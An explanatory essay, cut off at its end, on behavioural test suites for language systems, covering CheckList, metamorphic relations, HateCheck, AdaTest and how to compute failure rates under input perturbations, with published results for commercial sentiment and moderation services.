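# Behavioural test suites and perturbation sensitivity in deployed language systems

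## Testing a language system by changing its inputs

A behavioural test suite is a set of tests for evaluating a software system only by its outputs on chosen inputs. For language systems (classifiers, translators, question-answering tools, chatbots), testers often change one thing in a text and check that the output changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. Organisations that buy or deploy these systems use the results as evidence of robustness, often because they cannot inspect the systems' internals.

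Suppose an airline buys a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, to sort the messages its customers post. The vendor reports 95% accuracy. The classifier labels a message about a lost bag in San Jose as negative. When someone replaces San Jose with Denver, it labels the message as neutral, though the customer's sentiment hasn't changed.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, swapped place names in tweets addressed to airlines and sent both versions to sentiment services that were on sale in November 2019. The swap should not affect sentiment, but Google's service changed its answer on 20.8% of the tweets, Amazon's on 14.8% and Microsoft's on 7.0%.

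### Why the accuracy figure can miss this

The vendor's 95% comes from a standard procedure. Developers collect texts with known answers, set aside a random portion (the held-out data), train the model on the rest, and count how often it is right on the held-out data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a kind of contract about aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. A system can meet that contract and still have the San Jose problem, because the contract covers only aggregate performance, and only on data from the same distribution.

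Suppose most of the tweets that mention Denver come from a week of snow and cancelled flights. A classifier that treats the word "Denver" as a sign of complaint will score a little better on the training data, and also on the held-out data, because a random split puts tweets from that week in both sets. Researchers call this a shortcut. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) give the example of a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by the hooks at the edges of the images. They point out that a shortcut may go unnoticed until deployment, when the X-rays no longer have the hooks or the tweets no longer come from a snowy week.

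Averaging hides the fault too. If 2% of the held-out messages name a city, and the classifier gets a fifth of those wrong because of the city, accuracy drops by 0.4 percentage points, which is too small to prompt an investigation. Rescoring the model after swapping all the cities might not reveal the fault either. If the swap turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though the system treats twenty customers differently. To see the fault, testers have to compare the classifier's answers to the two versions of each message.

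An experiment by D'Amour and colleagues suggests that cleaner data alone may not make a model robust to changed inputs. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an older language model from Google, for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The versions (five rounds of initial training, with twenty rounds of task training on each) used the same data and method and differed only in the random seed. On one standard held-out set, all 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. Their scores varied much more on tests that added spelling errors or empty phrases such as "and true is true", and the held-out score was a poor guide to which models would do well. The rank correlations between held-out accuracy and stress-test accuracy ran from −0.07 to 0.43, and most were below 0.2.

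The same team found a similar spread for word swaps. For various professions, they had models rate how similar a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They then measured how closely the gap between the two ratings correlated with the real share of women in each profession. Across models that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The same training data could therefore produce a model that relied weakly or strongly on gender, depending on the seed.

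BERT is small by current standards, and the spread may be smaller in a newer model, but I don't think the basic point depends on BERT's size.

A developer who selects models by held-out accuracy has no control over behaviour that metric does not measure. D'Amour and colleagues also conclude that a stress-test result applies only to the particular trained model tested, not to its architecture or training method. A buyer whose vendor retrains the classifier every few months should therefore test it after each retraining.

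### Black boxes, and robustness to what

The airline in the example has black-box access, meaning it can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access would let it inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes on a given input) and its gradients (how its output would shift under tiny changes to those numbers or to the input). Vendors of commercial services rarely offer white-box access, but black-box testing, which software engineers also call behavioural testing, doesn't require it. Because the tests use only inputs and outputs, they run unchanged on any model, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, so a buyer can compare two vendors even if neither shares its code.

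A perturbation is a controlled change to an input, such as a typo, a swapped name or a paraphrase. Sensitivity is the tendency of a system's output to change under a given type of perturbation. Some sensitivity is necessary, since a sentiment classifier that ignored the word "not" would misclassify many negated sentences. Sensitivity is a problem when the perturbation is label-preserving, meaning that it doesn't change the correct answer.

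"Robust" is the word that vendors prefer, and on its own it means very little. Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness always relates several things: a *target* that should stay stable, a *modifier* that someone changes, a *domain* of permitted changes, and a *tolerance* for how far the target may move. In symbols, the target $T$ is robust to the modifier $M$ over the domain $D$ with tolerance $\alpha$ if

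$$d(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m) \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } m \in D,$$

where $do(M)=m$ means that someone sets the modifier to the value $m$, and $d$ measures how far the target moves as a result.

For the airline, the target is the classifier's output on a message, the modifier is the place name, and the domain might be a list of forty cities. The tester chooses the tolerance. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only when both the predicted label changed and the model's probability moved by more than 0.1, so that small shifts across a cut-off didn't count. Freiesleben and Grote would set the tolerance lower for a tool that supports clinical decisions than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

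A claim that leaves any of these blank has no definite content. A tester also can't fill in one and assume the rest, since a classifier that handles forty different cities may still fail when the input contains a typo. When D'Amour and colleagues compared their 100 models across different stress tests, doing well on one test was only weakly related to doing well on another, except for some pairs of tests that targeted the same weakness.

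### Testing without knowing the right answer

Any test needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct. In language work, the usual oracle is a label written by a person. Labels take time and money to produce, and Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that large language models have made the shortage worse. A company used to need a big labelled dataset to train a classifier, and it could hold some back for testing. Now it can deploy a ready-made model with a few examples in the instructions, so it usually has no labelled data for testing. The outputs are also harder to label, since many are open-ended, several answers may be acceptable, and two annotators may disagree about what is correct.

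Software engineers faced this difficulty, called the oracle problem, long before language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), the technical report that introduced the method of that name, uses the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from $c$ to $a$ must equal the shortest distance from $a$ to $c$. In the example, a faulty program returns a plausible distance of 34 for the trip from $c$ to $a$, by way of $d$ and $b$. The report proposes running the trip backwards, and running the legs from $c$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $a$ separately, since their distances should add up to 34. Together these extra runs expose the bug without anyone needing to know the true distance.

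The sine function gives a smaller example. Few people could say what $\sin(1.234)$ is to a hundred digits, so few could check a program that claims to compute it. But everyone who has done trigonometry knows that

$$\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x.$$

The tester runs the program on 1.234 and again on $\pi - 1.234$, then compares the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong, though the test does not show which. Agreement does not show that either is right, because a program that returned zero for every input would also pass.

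A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation: it states how outputs must be related when their inputs are related in a given way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form for a system $f$ and two or more inputs as

$$R_i(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n)).$$

If the relation $R_i$ holds between the inputs, the relation $R_o$ must hold between the outputs. The tester starts from a *source* input, transforms it into a *follow-up* input that satisfies $R_i$, runs the system on both, and reports a failure if $R_o$ is false. For the sine program, $R_i$ is $x_2 = \pi - x_1$ and $R_o$ is $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$. For a language system, one useful relation is:

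- $R_i$: $x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$
- $R_o$: $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$

Cho and colleagues used this relation to catch a version of GPT-4 in an inconsistency. They gave the model an inference problem about a man playing, where the question was whether it followed that he was performing. The model answered "neutral", meaning that the text did not settle the matter. They paraphrased the input, kept the instructions the same, and the model answered "entailment", meaning that it did follow. The two answers cannot both be right, and a script can detect that without knowing which is wrong. (The first was right, as it happens. He could have been playing at home.)

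This method saves effort because a tester writes the relation once and can then apply it to any text they can paraphrase. Cho and colleagues got 561,267 test executions from 36 relations across three models. However, while $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$ is a theorem, a person or program has to judge whether one sentence paraphrases another, and that judgement can be wrong. A failed test may therefore be a false positive, a reported failure that human judgement does not confirm as a fault.

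### Three types of test

Ribeiro and colleagues sorted behavioural tests for language systems into three types as part of CheckList, their method for building suites.

A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple labelled examples that check one behaviour. To check that a sentiment classifier handles negation, a tester might write "I didn't love the food" and many similar sentences, all of which the classifier should label negative. This type of test needs labels, but they are easy to produce because the tester writes the sentences to a pattern and so knows the answers in advance. It is modelled on the unit test, a small check that programmers write for a single piece of code.

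An **invariance test** fails if a label-preserving perturbation changes the output. One such test swaps San Jose for Denver. Invariance tests need no labels, so the airline can run them directly on its customers' messages.

A **directional expectation test** fails if the output does not change as expected after a perturbation. For example, adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet aimed at an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. This test doesn't need a label for the original tweet either. Sometimes the perturbation determines the correct answer. If a tester starts with two questions about the population of England and changes England to Turkey in only one, a duplicate-question detector should classify the questions as different, regardless of its output for the original pair.

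Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, and as with the sine test, a system that gives wrong answers can still pass them. A classifier that answered "neutral" to everything would pass every invariance test, and it would pass the "You are lame." test because its output never becomes more positive. It would fail the minimum functionality tests, which is a good reason to keep some labelled examples in a suite even when unlabelled text is plentiful.

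If the airline runs a suite of all three types, the results by themselves will not let it promise that its system is robust, because the formula for robustness covers every change in the domain and a suite tries only a sample of them. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the commercial services passed their simple fairness checks, always rating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but the paper concludes only that the services are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". A promise covering every change requires certified robustness, which is a proof, or a bound with stated confidence, that no perturbation in a defined set changes the output for a given input.

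The airline may also want to know why Denver changed the answer. Terragni observes that in ordinary software, a failing test leads the programmer to a particular place in the code. With a language model, the cause may lie somewhere in billions of parameters, trained on data that the tester never saw. The swap shows that the city affected the answer to that message, but not why. The model may have tied Denver to snowstorms, it may handle unfamiliar place names badly, or it may have been so close to undecided that almost any edit would have changed its answer. How much a tester can learn about a model's reasons from its sensitivities alone is a separate question from what a deployer can promise.

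## How a test suite is built and what CheckList found

A tester who knows the three types of test still has to decide which behaviours to check, and needs enough cases to catch a fault that appears only with certain wordings. Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList to help with both. It consists of a grid that prompts testers for ideas and a free software tool that turns one idea into many test cases.

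### The grid

The columns of the grid are the three test types. The rows are capabilities, meaning general language skills that most tasks require. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten:

- vocabulary
- taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms and categories)
- robustness to typos and irrelevant additions
- named entities, such as people and places
- fairness
- the order of events in time
- negation
- coreference (working out whom "she" refers to)
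- semantic roles (who did what to whom)
- logic, such as consistency between related answers

For each cell, the tester considers how a test of that type could check that skill in the given task. A cell may hold several tests or none. The test that replaces San Jose with Denver belongs in the named-entity row, under invariance.

It helps to use more than one type of test for each capability. Google's sentiment service passed every minimum functionality test for named entities but failed about a fifth of the location swaps described earlier. Labelled examples alone would have revealed no fault in how it handled named entities.

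### Templates

A template is a sentence with slots, and the tester supplies a list of words for each slot. Here is a small one, close to an example in the paper:

`I {NEGATION} {VERB} the {THING}.`

- NEGATION: didn't, don't, can't say I
- VERB: love, like, enjoy, appreciate
- THING: food, flight, service, crew, seat

The tool combines every negation with every verb and every thing. Mathematicians call the full set of combinations a Cartesian product, and its size is the product of the sizes of the lists:

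$$3 \times 4 \times 5 = 60.$$

All sixty sentences should come out negative, so the tester writes one label for the whole set. One more verb adds fifteen cases.

The sixty cases are not independent, though, so the failure rate depends on what the tester put in the template's lists. Suppose the classifier goes wrong only on "can't say I". It then fails 20 of the 60 cases, or 33%. If the tester adds a fourth negation that the classifier handles correctly, the same classifier fails 20 of 80, or 25%.

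Thinking of good words for the lists takes effort, so CheckList suggests some using RoBERTa, a masked language model, which is trained to guess hidden words in a sentence. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists and can reuse them in other templates. Some slots need no sorting, since almost any noun that fits "This is a good ___" will do. CheckList also comes with lists of first names, surnames, cities, countries, nationalities and religions.

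Because the tester controls each slot, they can also change one list and compare the results. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a version of BERT trained to answer questions about a short text. They gave it texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. When the right answer was the woman, the model wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of cases. When the names were swapped and the right answer was the man, it wrongly chose the woman in only 3.2%. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly chose the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%.

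### Perturbation functions

Customers rarely write sentences as tidy as the ones templates produce. CheckList's other source of cases is existing text, which it alters with perturbation functions, small programs that take a text and return a changed copy. The tool includes functions that swap two neighbouring letters to imitate a typo, add or expand contractions, and replace names of people and places.

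These functions are harder to write than templates because they have to work on sentences the tester has never seen. A function that swaps cities must find the city names, and it should not change "Denver" in a message about the singer John Denver. But one function can produce many test cases. If 500 of the airline's messages name a city and the function tries ten replacements in each, the tester gets 5,000 pairs to compare.

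RoBERTa can also suggest neutral words to replace "that" or "the" in a particular sentence. To replace words with synonyms, CheckList combines RoBERTa's suggestions with WordNet, a database of word meanings, and keeps only the synonyms that fit the context.

The BERT and RoBERTa classifiers in the study show how the two-part rule for invariance failures (a changed label *and* a probability shift above 0.1) works in practice. They output a probability that a text is positive, and the researchers treated anything between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral:

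| Probability before | Probability after | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.36 | negative to neutral | pass, because the shift is only 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | positive both times | pass, because the label is the same |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | negative to neutral | fail |

Under this rule, the published failure rates understate how often labels changed. This matters to an airline that sends negative and neutral messages to different queues, because a message whose score moves from 0.32 to 0.36 still ends up in the wrong queue.

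### The sentiment services in November 2019

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their suite on paid sentiment analysis services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on BERT and RoBERTa. They trained the last two further on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. For the invariance and directional tests, they perturbed unlabelled tweets addressed to airlines. The table gives failure rates in per cent for some of the tests.

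| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Invariance:* add a random web link or user handle | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| *Invariance:* swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| *Invariance:* swap locations | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| *Invariance:* swap people's names | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| *Directional:* add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
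| *Minimum functionality:* short neutral sentences | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| *Minimum functionality:* "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| *Minimum functionality:* "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

Amazon's service changed its answer on about a quarter of the tweets when the testers added a meaningless link or handle. Google's score became more positive by over 0.1 in about a third of cases when they added a phrase such as "You are lame." All three services failed nearly every case where the negation came at the end of the sentence.

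These figures describe the products in November 2019. A repeat in April 2020 gave similar results, but both sets are too old to use for judging what the three companies sell now. They still show what a test suite could find in mature products with many customers.

BERT and RoBERTa often failed on neutral sentences because they were trained on SST-2, which has only positive and negative labels, so neither model had learned to answer "neutral". Among the tests the paper reports, they did better than the commercial services on almost every one that did not call for a neutral answer. This surprised Ribeiro and colleagues, because the vendors listed social media as a use for their products, while BERT and RoBERTa had learned from film reviews.

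### Negation in the benchmark and in the suite

The SST-2 validation set, the held-out data on which researchers usually report results, also contains negation, in about 18% of its sentences. On those sentences, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%, only about one percentage point below each model's accuracy on the whole set. Someone who scored these sentences separately would have concluded that both models could handle negation.

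On the suite's tests, however, BERT failed 84.8% of the sentences with the negation at the end. When neutral words separated the negation from the word it applied to, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great," BERT failed 74.0% of the sentences and RoBERTa failed 30.2%.

The two results are compatible. A film review may contain the word "not" while other words make its verdict obvious, so a model can label it correctly without working out what the "not" applies to. The paper suggests that models take shortcuts of this kind. A template can remove the other clues. But the contrast is much stronger for BERT than for RoBERTa, which failed only 2.6% of sentences like "The food is not poor", so the benchmark did not hide the same fault in both models.

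The weight the template results deserve depends on how closely the templates resemble what the airline's customers write. Few customers put a remark about Tuesday in the middle of a sentence, so BERT's 74% failure rate on such sentences does not mean that it misreads 74% of real negations.

### Whether CheckList helps testers

Two user studies in the same paper looked at whether people find more faults with CheckList than without it.

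In the first, the researchers spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and on its own focused datasets, including one for negation. The team came up with roughly 30 tests, and the researchers helped implement about 20 of them. Some covered things the researchers had not thought of, such as hashtags that run words together ("#IHateYou") and complaints that depend on what a customer expects, such as a remark that there was no air conditioning.

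The team reported many previously unknown bugs and said it would use CheckList in future development. It also said it could test negation more thoroughly with CheckList than with its existing benchmark. This is encouraging, but the session had no comparison group, and five hours of concentrated testing with expert help might have turned up new bugs with any method. The paper gives no count of the bugs. Its first author worked at Microsoft Research, so the team was not an outside customer.

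In the second study, eighteen practitioners, eight from industry and ten from universities, each spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided as a comparison group, six received short descriptions of the capabilities, and six received both the descriptions and the template tools.

| Average per person | Unaided | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
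|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A serious bug here is a failing test that the participant rated at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 means "worth investigating and fixing" and 5 means that no model with the bug should be in production. Participants rated their own discoveries, and someone who has just found a failure with a newly learned method may be inclined to rate it highly. The researchers had one person who had written none of the tests rate the bugs again, and the overall results were nearly identical. That makes it less likely that participants inflated their ratings, but one extra rater is a weak check, and neither set of ratings measures how much a failure would matter to a company's users.

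Each failing test counts as a separate bug, even when two tests expose the same weakness, so people who write more tests have more chances to add to their count. But the number of tests doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between the groups. The unaided group averaged about 0.38 serious bugs per test written, and the capabilities-only group about 0.54.

With six people in each group, the difference between 2.2 and 5.5 serious bugs is large compared with the spreads the paper reports (±1.2 and ±1.7), but the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 is not. Most of the benefit appears to have come from a short list of things to think about. Templates multiplied the number of test cases by about forty but increased the number of serious bugs found only slightly, if at all. The unaided participants mainly tested typos, vocabulary and synonyms, and none tested negation or the order of events.

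All participants wrote only minimum functionality tests because the session was short. The study therefore offers no evidence on whether perturbation functions help people find more bugs.

### A suite for one task

The ten capabilities apply to almost any task, so they leave out what is specific to each one. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test suite for programs that detect hate speech. To choose what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs, most of which monitor and report online hate. Several interviewees said that moderation systems wrongly flag counter-speech, which quotes or refers to a hateful remark to condemn it.

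The researchers kept 29 of 59 candidate behaviours. Eighteen are forms of hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven are harmless texts, each written as a close contrast to a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". A detector that only looks for alarming words will do well on the hateful cases but badly on many of the contrasts.

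Most of the 3,901 cases came from 460 templates. Five trained annotators labelled each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed that case and every other case from the same template, which left 3,728 cases.

They ran the suite on two commercial products, among other models. Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, was over 95% accurate on eleven of the eighteen hateful behaviours when they tested it in December 2020. But it wrongly flagged most sentences that negate hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" (3.8% accuracy), and most counter-speech that quotes hate (15.6%). SiftNinja, from Two Hat, labelled nearly everything harmless and caught only 9.0% of the hateful cases.

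The templates also allowed a comparison between target groups, since the sentences differed only in the group they named. One BERT model was right on 34.9% of the cases about women and on roughly 70% of the cases about each of the other groups.

Perspective's trouble with counter-speech was also common in later and larger models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports average error rates of 93.75% for Llama-3, 84.81% for Flan-T5 and 76.63% for Mistral on *HateCheck* cases that quote hate to condemn it. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the suite to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and tested models including Google's Gemini and OpenAI's o3. Counter-speech was again the weakest area, and negated hate was also difficult. o3 dates from 2025, so current models may do better, but anyone buying a moderation system has good reason to run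 these tests on it.

### Tests that a model proposes

People write tests slowly, and they tend to write what they have already thought of. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, gave part of the work to a language model. Their tool, AdaTest, runs in a loop:

1. The tester starts with a few tests on a topic, which the target system may well pass.
2. The tool puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, which writes between 25 and 150 similar ones.
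3. The tool runs these on the target system and ranks them by how badly the system did.
4. The tester reads the top few, discards those with a wrong expected answer, and files the rest under topics.
5. The accepted tests go into the next prompt.

Each round tends to move closer to a failure. One tester began with "This is not good", which Microsoft's sentiment service gave a probability of 0 of being positive. Later suggestions included "I didn't think the pizza was any good", which scored 0.28, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the service wrongly rated as positive with a probability of 0.94.

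Ten people with a background in the field tested a sentiment service and GPT-2, an early text generator, with both AdaTest and CheckList in eight-minute sessions. After the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, participants had found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

Some of these failures were in topics where the older suite had found almost no failures. On CheckList's own templates, Microsoft's service had failed 4% of cases in a test that included clearly positive sentences and 0% in a test of negated positive ones. Participants found that the service correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral. Microsoft may have changed its service between the two studies, but a template written in one tense can easily miss a fault that appears in another.

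The two methods answer different questions. A fixed template gives a failure rate over a defined set of sentences. AdaTest hunts for failures and keeps them, so the share of failing tests in its collection says little about how often the system fails in use. Forty failures on one topic might come from a system that gets one message in a thousand wrong. (Ribeiro and Lundberg also used the failures to retrain models, which raises problems of its own.)

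*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a successor, AdaTest++, which displays the tester's topics as a tree of folders and suggests new topics separately from new tests. It also adds a "Not sure" button for outputs that the tester can't confidently judge and would otherwise have to mark "pass" or "fail".

A language model can also write a whole suite in advance. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*, asked GPT-3.5 for 40 examples of each *HateCheck* behaviour for each target group, leaving out the spelling tests. A second model then filtered out examples that didn't fit. For a test of negated hate, for instance, it checked that the text contained a negation and became hateful without it. The filter reduced 5,874 examples to 4,731.

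GPT-3.5's examples were more varied than *HateCheck*'s templates, and they exposed different faults. The detector HateBERT was over 90% accurate on most of *HateCheck*'s bluntest forms of hate, but did worse on GPT-3.5's versions, which often expressed contempt without slurs or swearing. Overall, it was less accurate on the GPT-3.5 examples for 13 behaviours and on the templates for 8. For harmless texts, the templates were usually harder.

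The main weakness of model-written tests is that some don't test what they should. An expert judged that 83% of sampled examples matched the intended behaviour before filtering and 89% after. GPT-3.5 did badly on the test for harmless words that resemble slurs, producing sentences such as "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!" Ng and colleagues had a similar problem in Southeast Asian languages, where only 72% of the model-written cases checked by native speakers met all the quality criteria. The most common defect was a mismatch with the intended test. A mismatched case can still have the right label, but if a system fails it, the failure is counted under the wrong behaviour.

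### Who decides what a suite covers

Programmers often measure coverage by the share of a program's lines that their tests run. Testers with only black-box access to a language model can't do this, so they have to define coverage by something outside the model, such as the list of capabilities, the words that fill the template slots or the messages they perturb. These choices determine which faults the suite can find.

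Small choices about what a test suite includes can matter as much as large ones. Ribeiro and Lundberg describe a team building a model to spot tasks in emails. The team had already used CheckList to swap names, but their list included names such as Karen and no pronouns. The model treated "Karen will implement the feature" and "I will implement the feature" differently, and the team learned this only when AdaTest suggested the second sentence.

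Testers can borrow from longer lists, such as the 191 metamorphic relations that Cho and colleagues collected from earlier research, but they still have to decide which ones suit the task. For hate speech, that decision depends partly on local law. Ng and colleagues had two experts per country consult legislation before proposing which protected groups the suite should cover. People living with HIV appear in the lists for the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers appear only in the list for Thailand. Language also limits which tests can be used. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, dropped the tests for slurs that a targeted group has reclaimed because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

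A test suite also has to leave out behaviours that can't be labelled clearly. Earlier research had identified humour as an important difficulty, but Röttger and colleagues left it out because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Their reason was sound, since a test with a disputed answer can't show that a model is wrong. As a result, though, the suite doesn't test how models handle jokes, which moderation teams will see often.

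Some recent suites measure their coverage against a document. *AdaT²* (2026) generates tests for customer-service agents in areas such as airlines and banking, then counts how many explicit boundaries in the agent's policy the tests reach, and on which sides. If an airline allowed free cancellation within 24 hours, a tester would want one request just inside the limit and another just outside it. The count is useful to a buyer as long as the policy mentions the behaviour they care about.

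Who writes the tests also affects whether they are realistic. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked 24 Americans without technical training, half of them progressive and half conservative, to find acceptable political statements that Perspective labels toxic. Each person wrote some statements for their own side and some while pretending to belong to the other. Other participants then judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for their side. They approved statements by real members of their side about twice as often as statements by people pretending to be members.

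## Measuring sensitivity to each type of perturbation

After running a suite, the tester groups the paired outputs by type of perturbation and calculates the failure rate for each type, which is the share of valid test cases in which the outputs break the expected relation. A table of these rates is called a sensitivity profile.

Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested a ready-made version of DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, that labels reviews as positive or negative. They altered about 200 short reviews by four rules, which replaced words with synonyms, added typos, moved words around or inserted a negation. The negation should reverse the label and the other changes should leave it alone. The label stayed the same in 100% of cases for synonyms, 98.5% for typos and 96.5% for word order, but negation reversed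 it in only 28.5%.

Here are the same results as failure rates, assuming exactly 200 cases for each rule:

| Perturbation | The label should | Failures | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | stay the same | 0 | 0% | upper limit only |
| Typos | stay the same | 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 4.3% |
| Word order | stay the same | 7 | 3.5% | 1.4% to 7.1% |
| Negation | change | 143 | 71.5% | 65% to 78% |

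### What counts as a failure

A label flip, meaning a change in the predicted label, is the simplest thing to count. A flip is a failure in an invariance test but the expected result in the negation test, so a flip rate means little unless the reader knows which relation applied.

A perturbation can change a system's confidence without changing its label. If a typo takes a message from 99% negative to 60% negative, the label stays the same, but a second typo might change it. Testers who can see the probabilities therefore also record the change in confidence. They should measure it on one fixed label, usually the one the system gave to the original text. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive with 95% confidence and then, after a word swap, negative with 95% confidence. A tester who compares the confidence of the top label each time will record no change.

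Something like this may have happened in the DistilBERT study. Karanam and Bhargav report an average confidence change of 0.0005 for word order, the smallest of the four, although word order flipped more labels than typos did. (Rises and falls may also have cancelled out in the average.)

A tolerance threshold, such as the 0.1 in CheckList's rule, also changes the failure rate. Suppose typos flip the label on 12 of 100 messages, and in 5 of those 12 the probability moves by less than the threshold. The failure rate is 12% without the tolerance and 7% with it. Either rule is defensible, but a buyer comparing two vendors needs to apply the same rule to both.

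A tester with access to the model's probabilities can do without labels. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) presents each physics problem in several versions that share one correct answer, and measures how far the log-probability of that answer falls between the base version and the worst of the others. It counts a problem as sensitive if the fall is at least 0.5 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Since $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, this means the model's probability for the correct answer drops to about 61% of its base value or less. When the versions differed in an irrelevant variable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was sensitive on 12 of 35 problems. The average fall was 0.515 nats, although about two thirds of the problems stayed below the threshold, so a few large falls must have pulled the average up. The researchers fixed the threshold in advance, so they couldn't choose one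 that gave the result they preferred.

Taking the worst of several versions has a side effect. If each of ten city swaps has an independent 5% chance of flipping a message, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

The same system could therefore have a failure rate of 5% or 40%, depending on whether the tester counts failed pairs or messages with at least one failure.

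When a system returns a list, the tester needs a measure of overlap. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had language models choose 20 genes from a table of experimental results and compared their lists by the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 16 genes score $16/24$, or about 0.67. For some models, a small change in the prompt's wording left almost no overlap. But one wording stressed statistical significance and the other stressed the size of the effect, so part of the change in the lists may have been correct.

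### Texts that the perturbation did not change

Suppose the airline runs its city-swapping function on 500 messages. Only 60 of them name a city, and the label changes on 12 of those. The failure rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%. Dividing by all 500 messages would wrongly give 2.4%.

In the other 440 messages the function had nothing to swap, so the classifier received the same text twice and gave the same answer twice. Those pairs could not fail. They carry no information about sensitivity to city names, and the tester has to remove them from the denominator. (The 2.4% does estimate how much of the airline's traffic the fault could affect, which is worth knowing as long as nobody mistakes it for the failure rate.)

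In a directional test, the same mistake makes the system look worse. If a rule fails to insert a negation, the predicted label doesn't change and the script records a failure.

Karanam and Bhargav do not report how many reviews each rule changed. Their synonym rule used a predefined list of words, so it would have left reviews without any of those words unchanged. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of reviews out of 200, so the denominator was probably 200 each time. If only 40 reviews contained a listed word, the perfect score for synonyms is based on 40 cases. If the negation rule changed only 100 reviews, the 57 reversals are a success rate of 57% instead of 28.5%. These counts of 40 and 100 are hypothetical, but nothing in the paper rules them out.

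Pairs that a perturbation leaves unchanged are easy to keep out of a test set. A script can compare each text before and after, drop the identical pairs and print how many remain. The test set in *Prototype Transformer* (2026) has 500 pairs for each of seven types of perturbation, and its synonym rule selects only words that differ from the original.

A perturbed text is an invalid test case if the perturbation changes the correct answer. For this reason, *Brittlebench* (2026) does not apply its typo function to equations.

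### How far the rate could be off

Three failures in 200 is 1.5%, but a different 200 reviews might have produced one failure or six. A confidence interval shows how much such luck could matter. The textbook formula for a failure rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ cases is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

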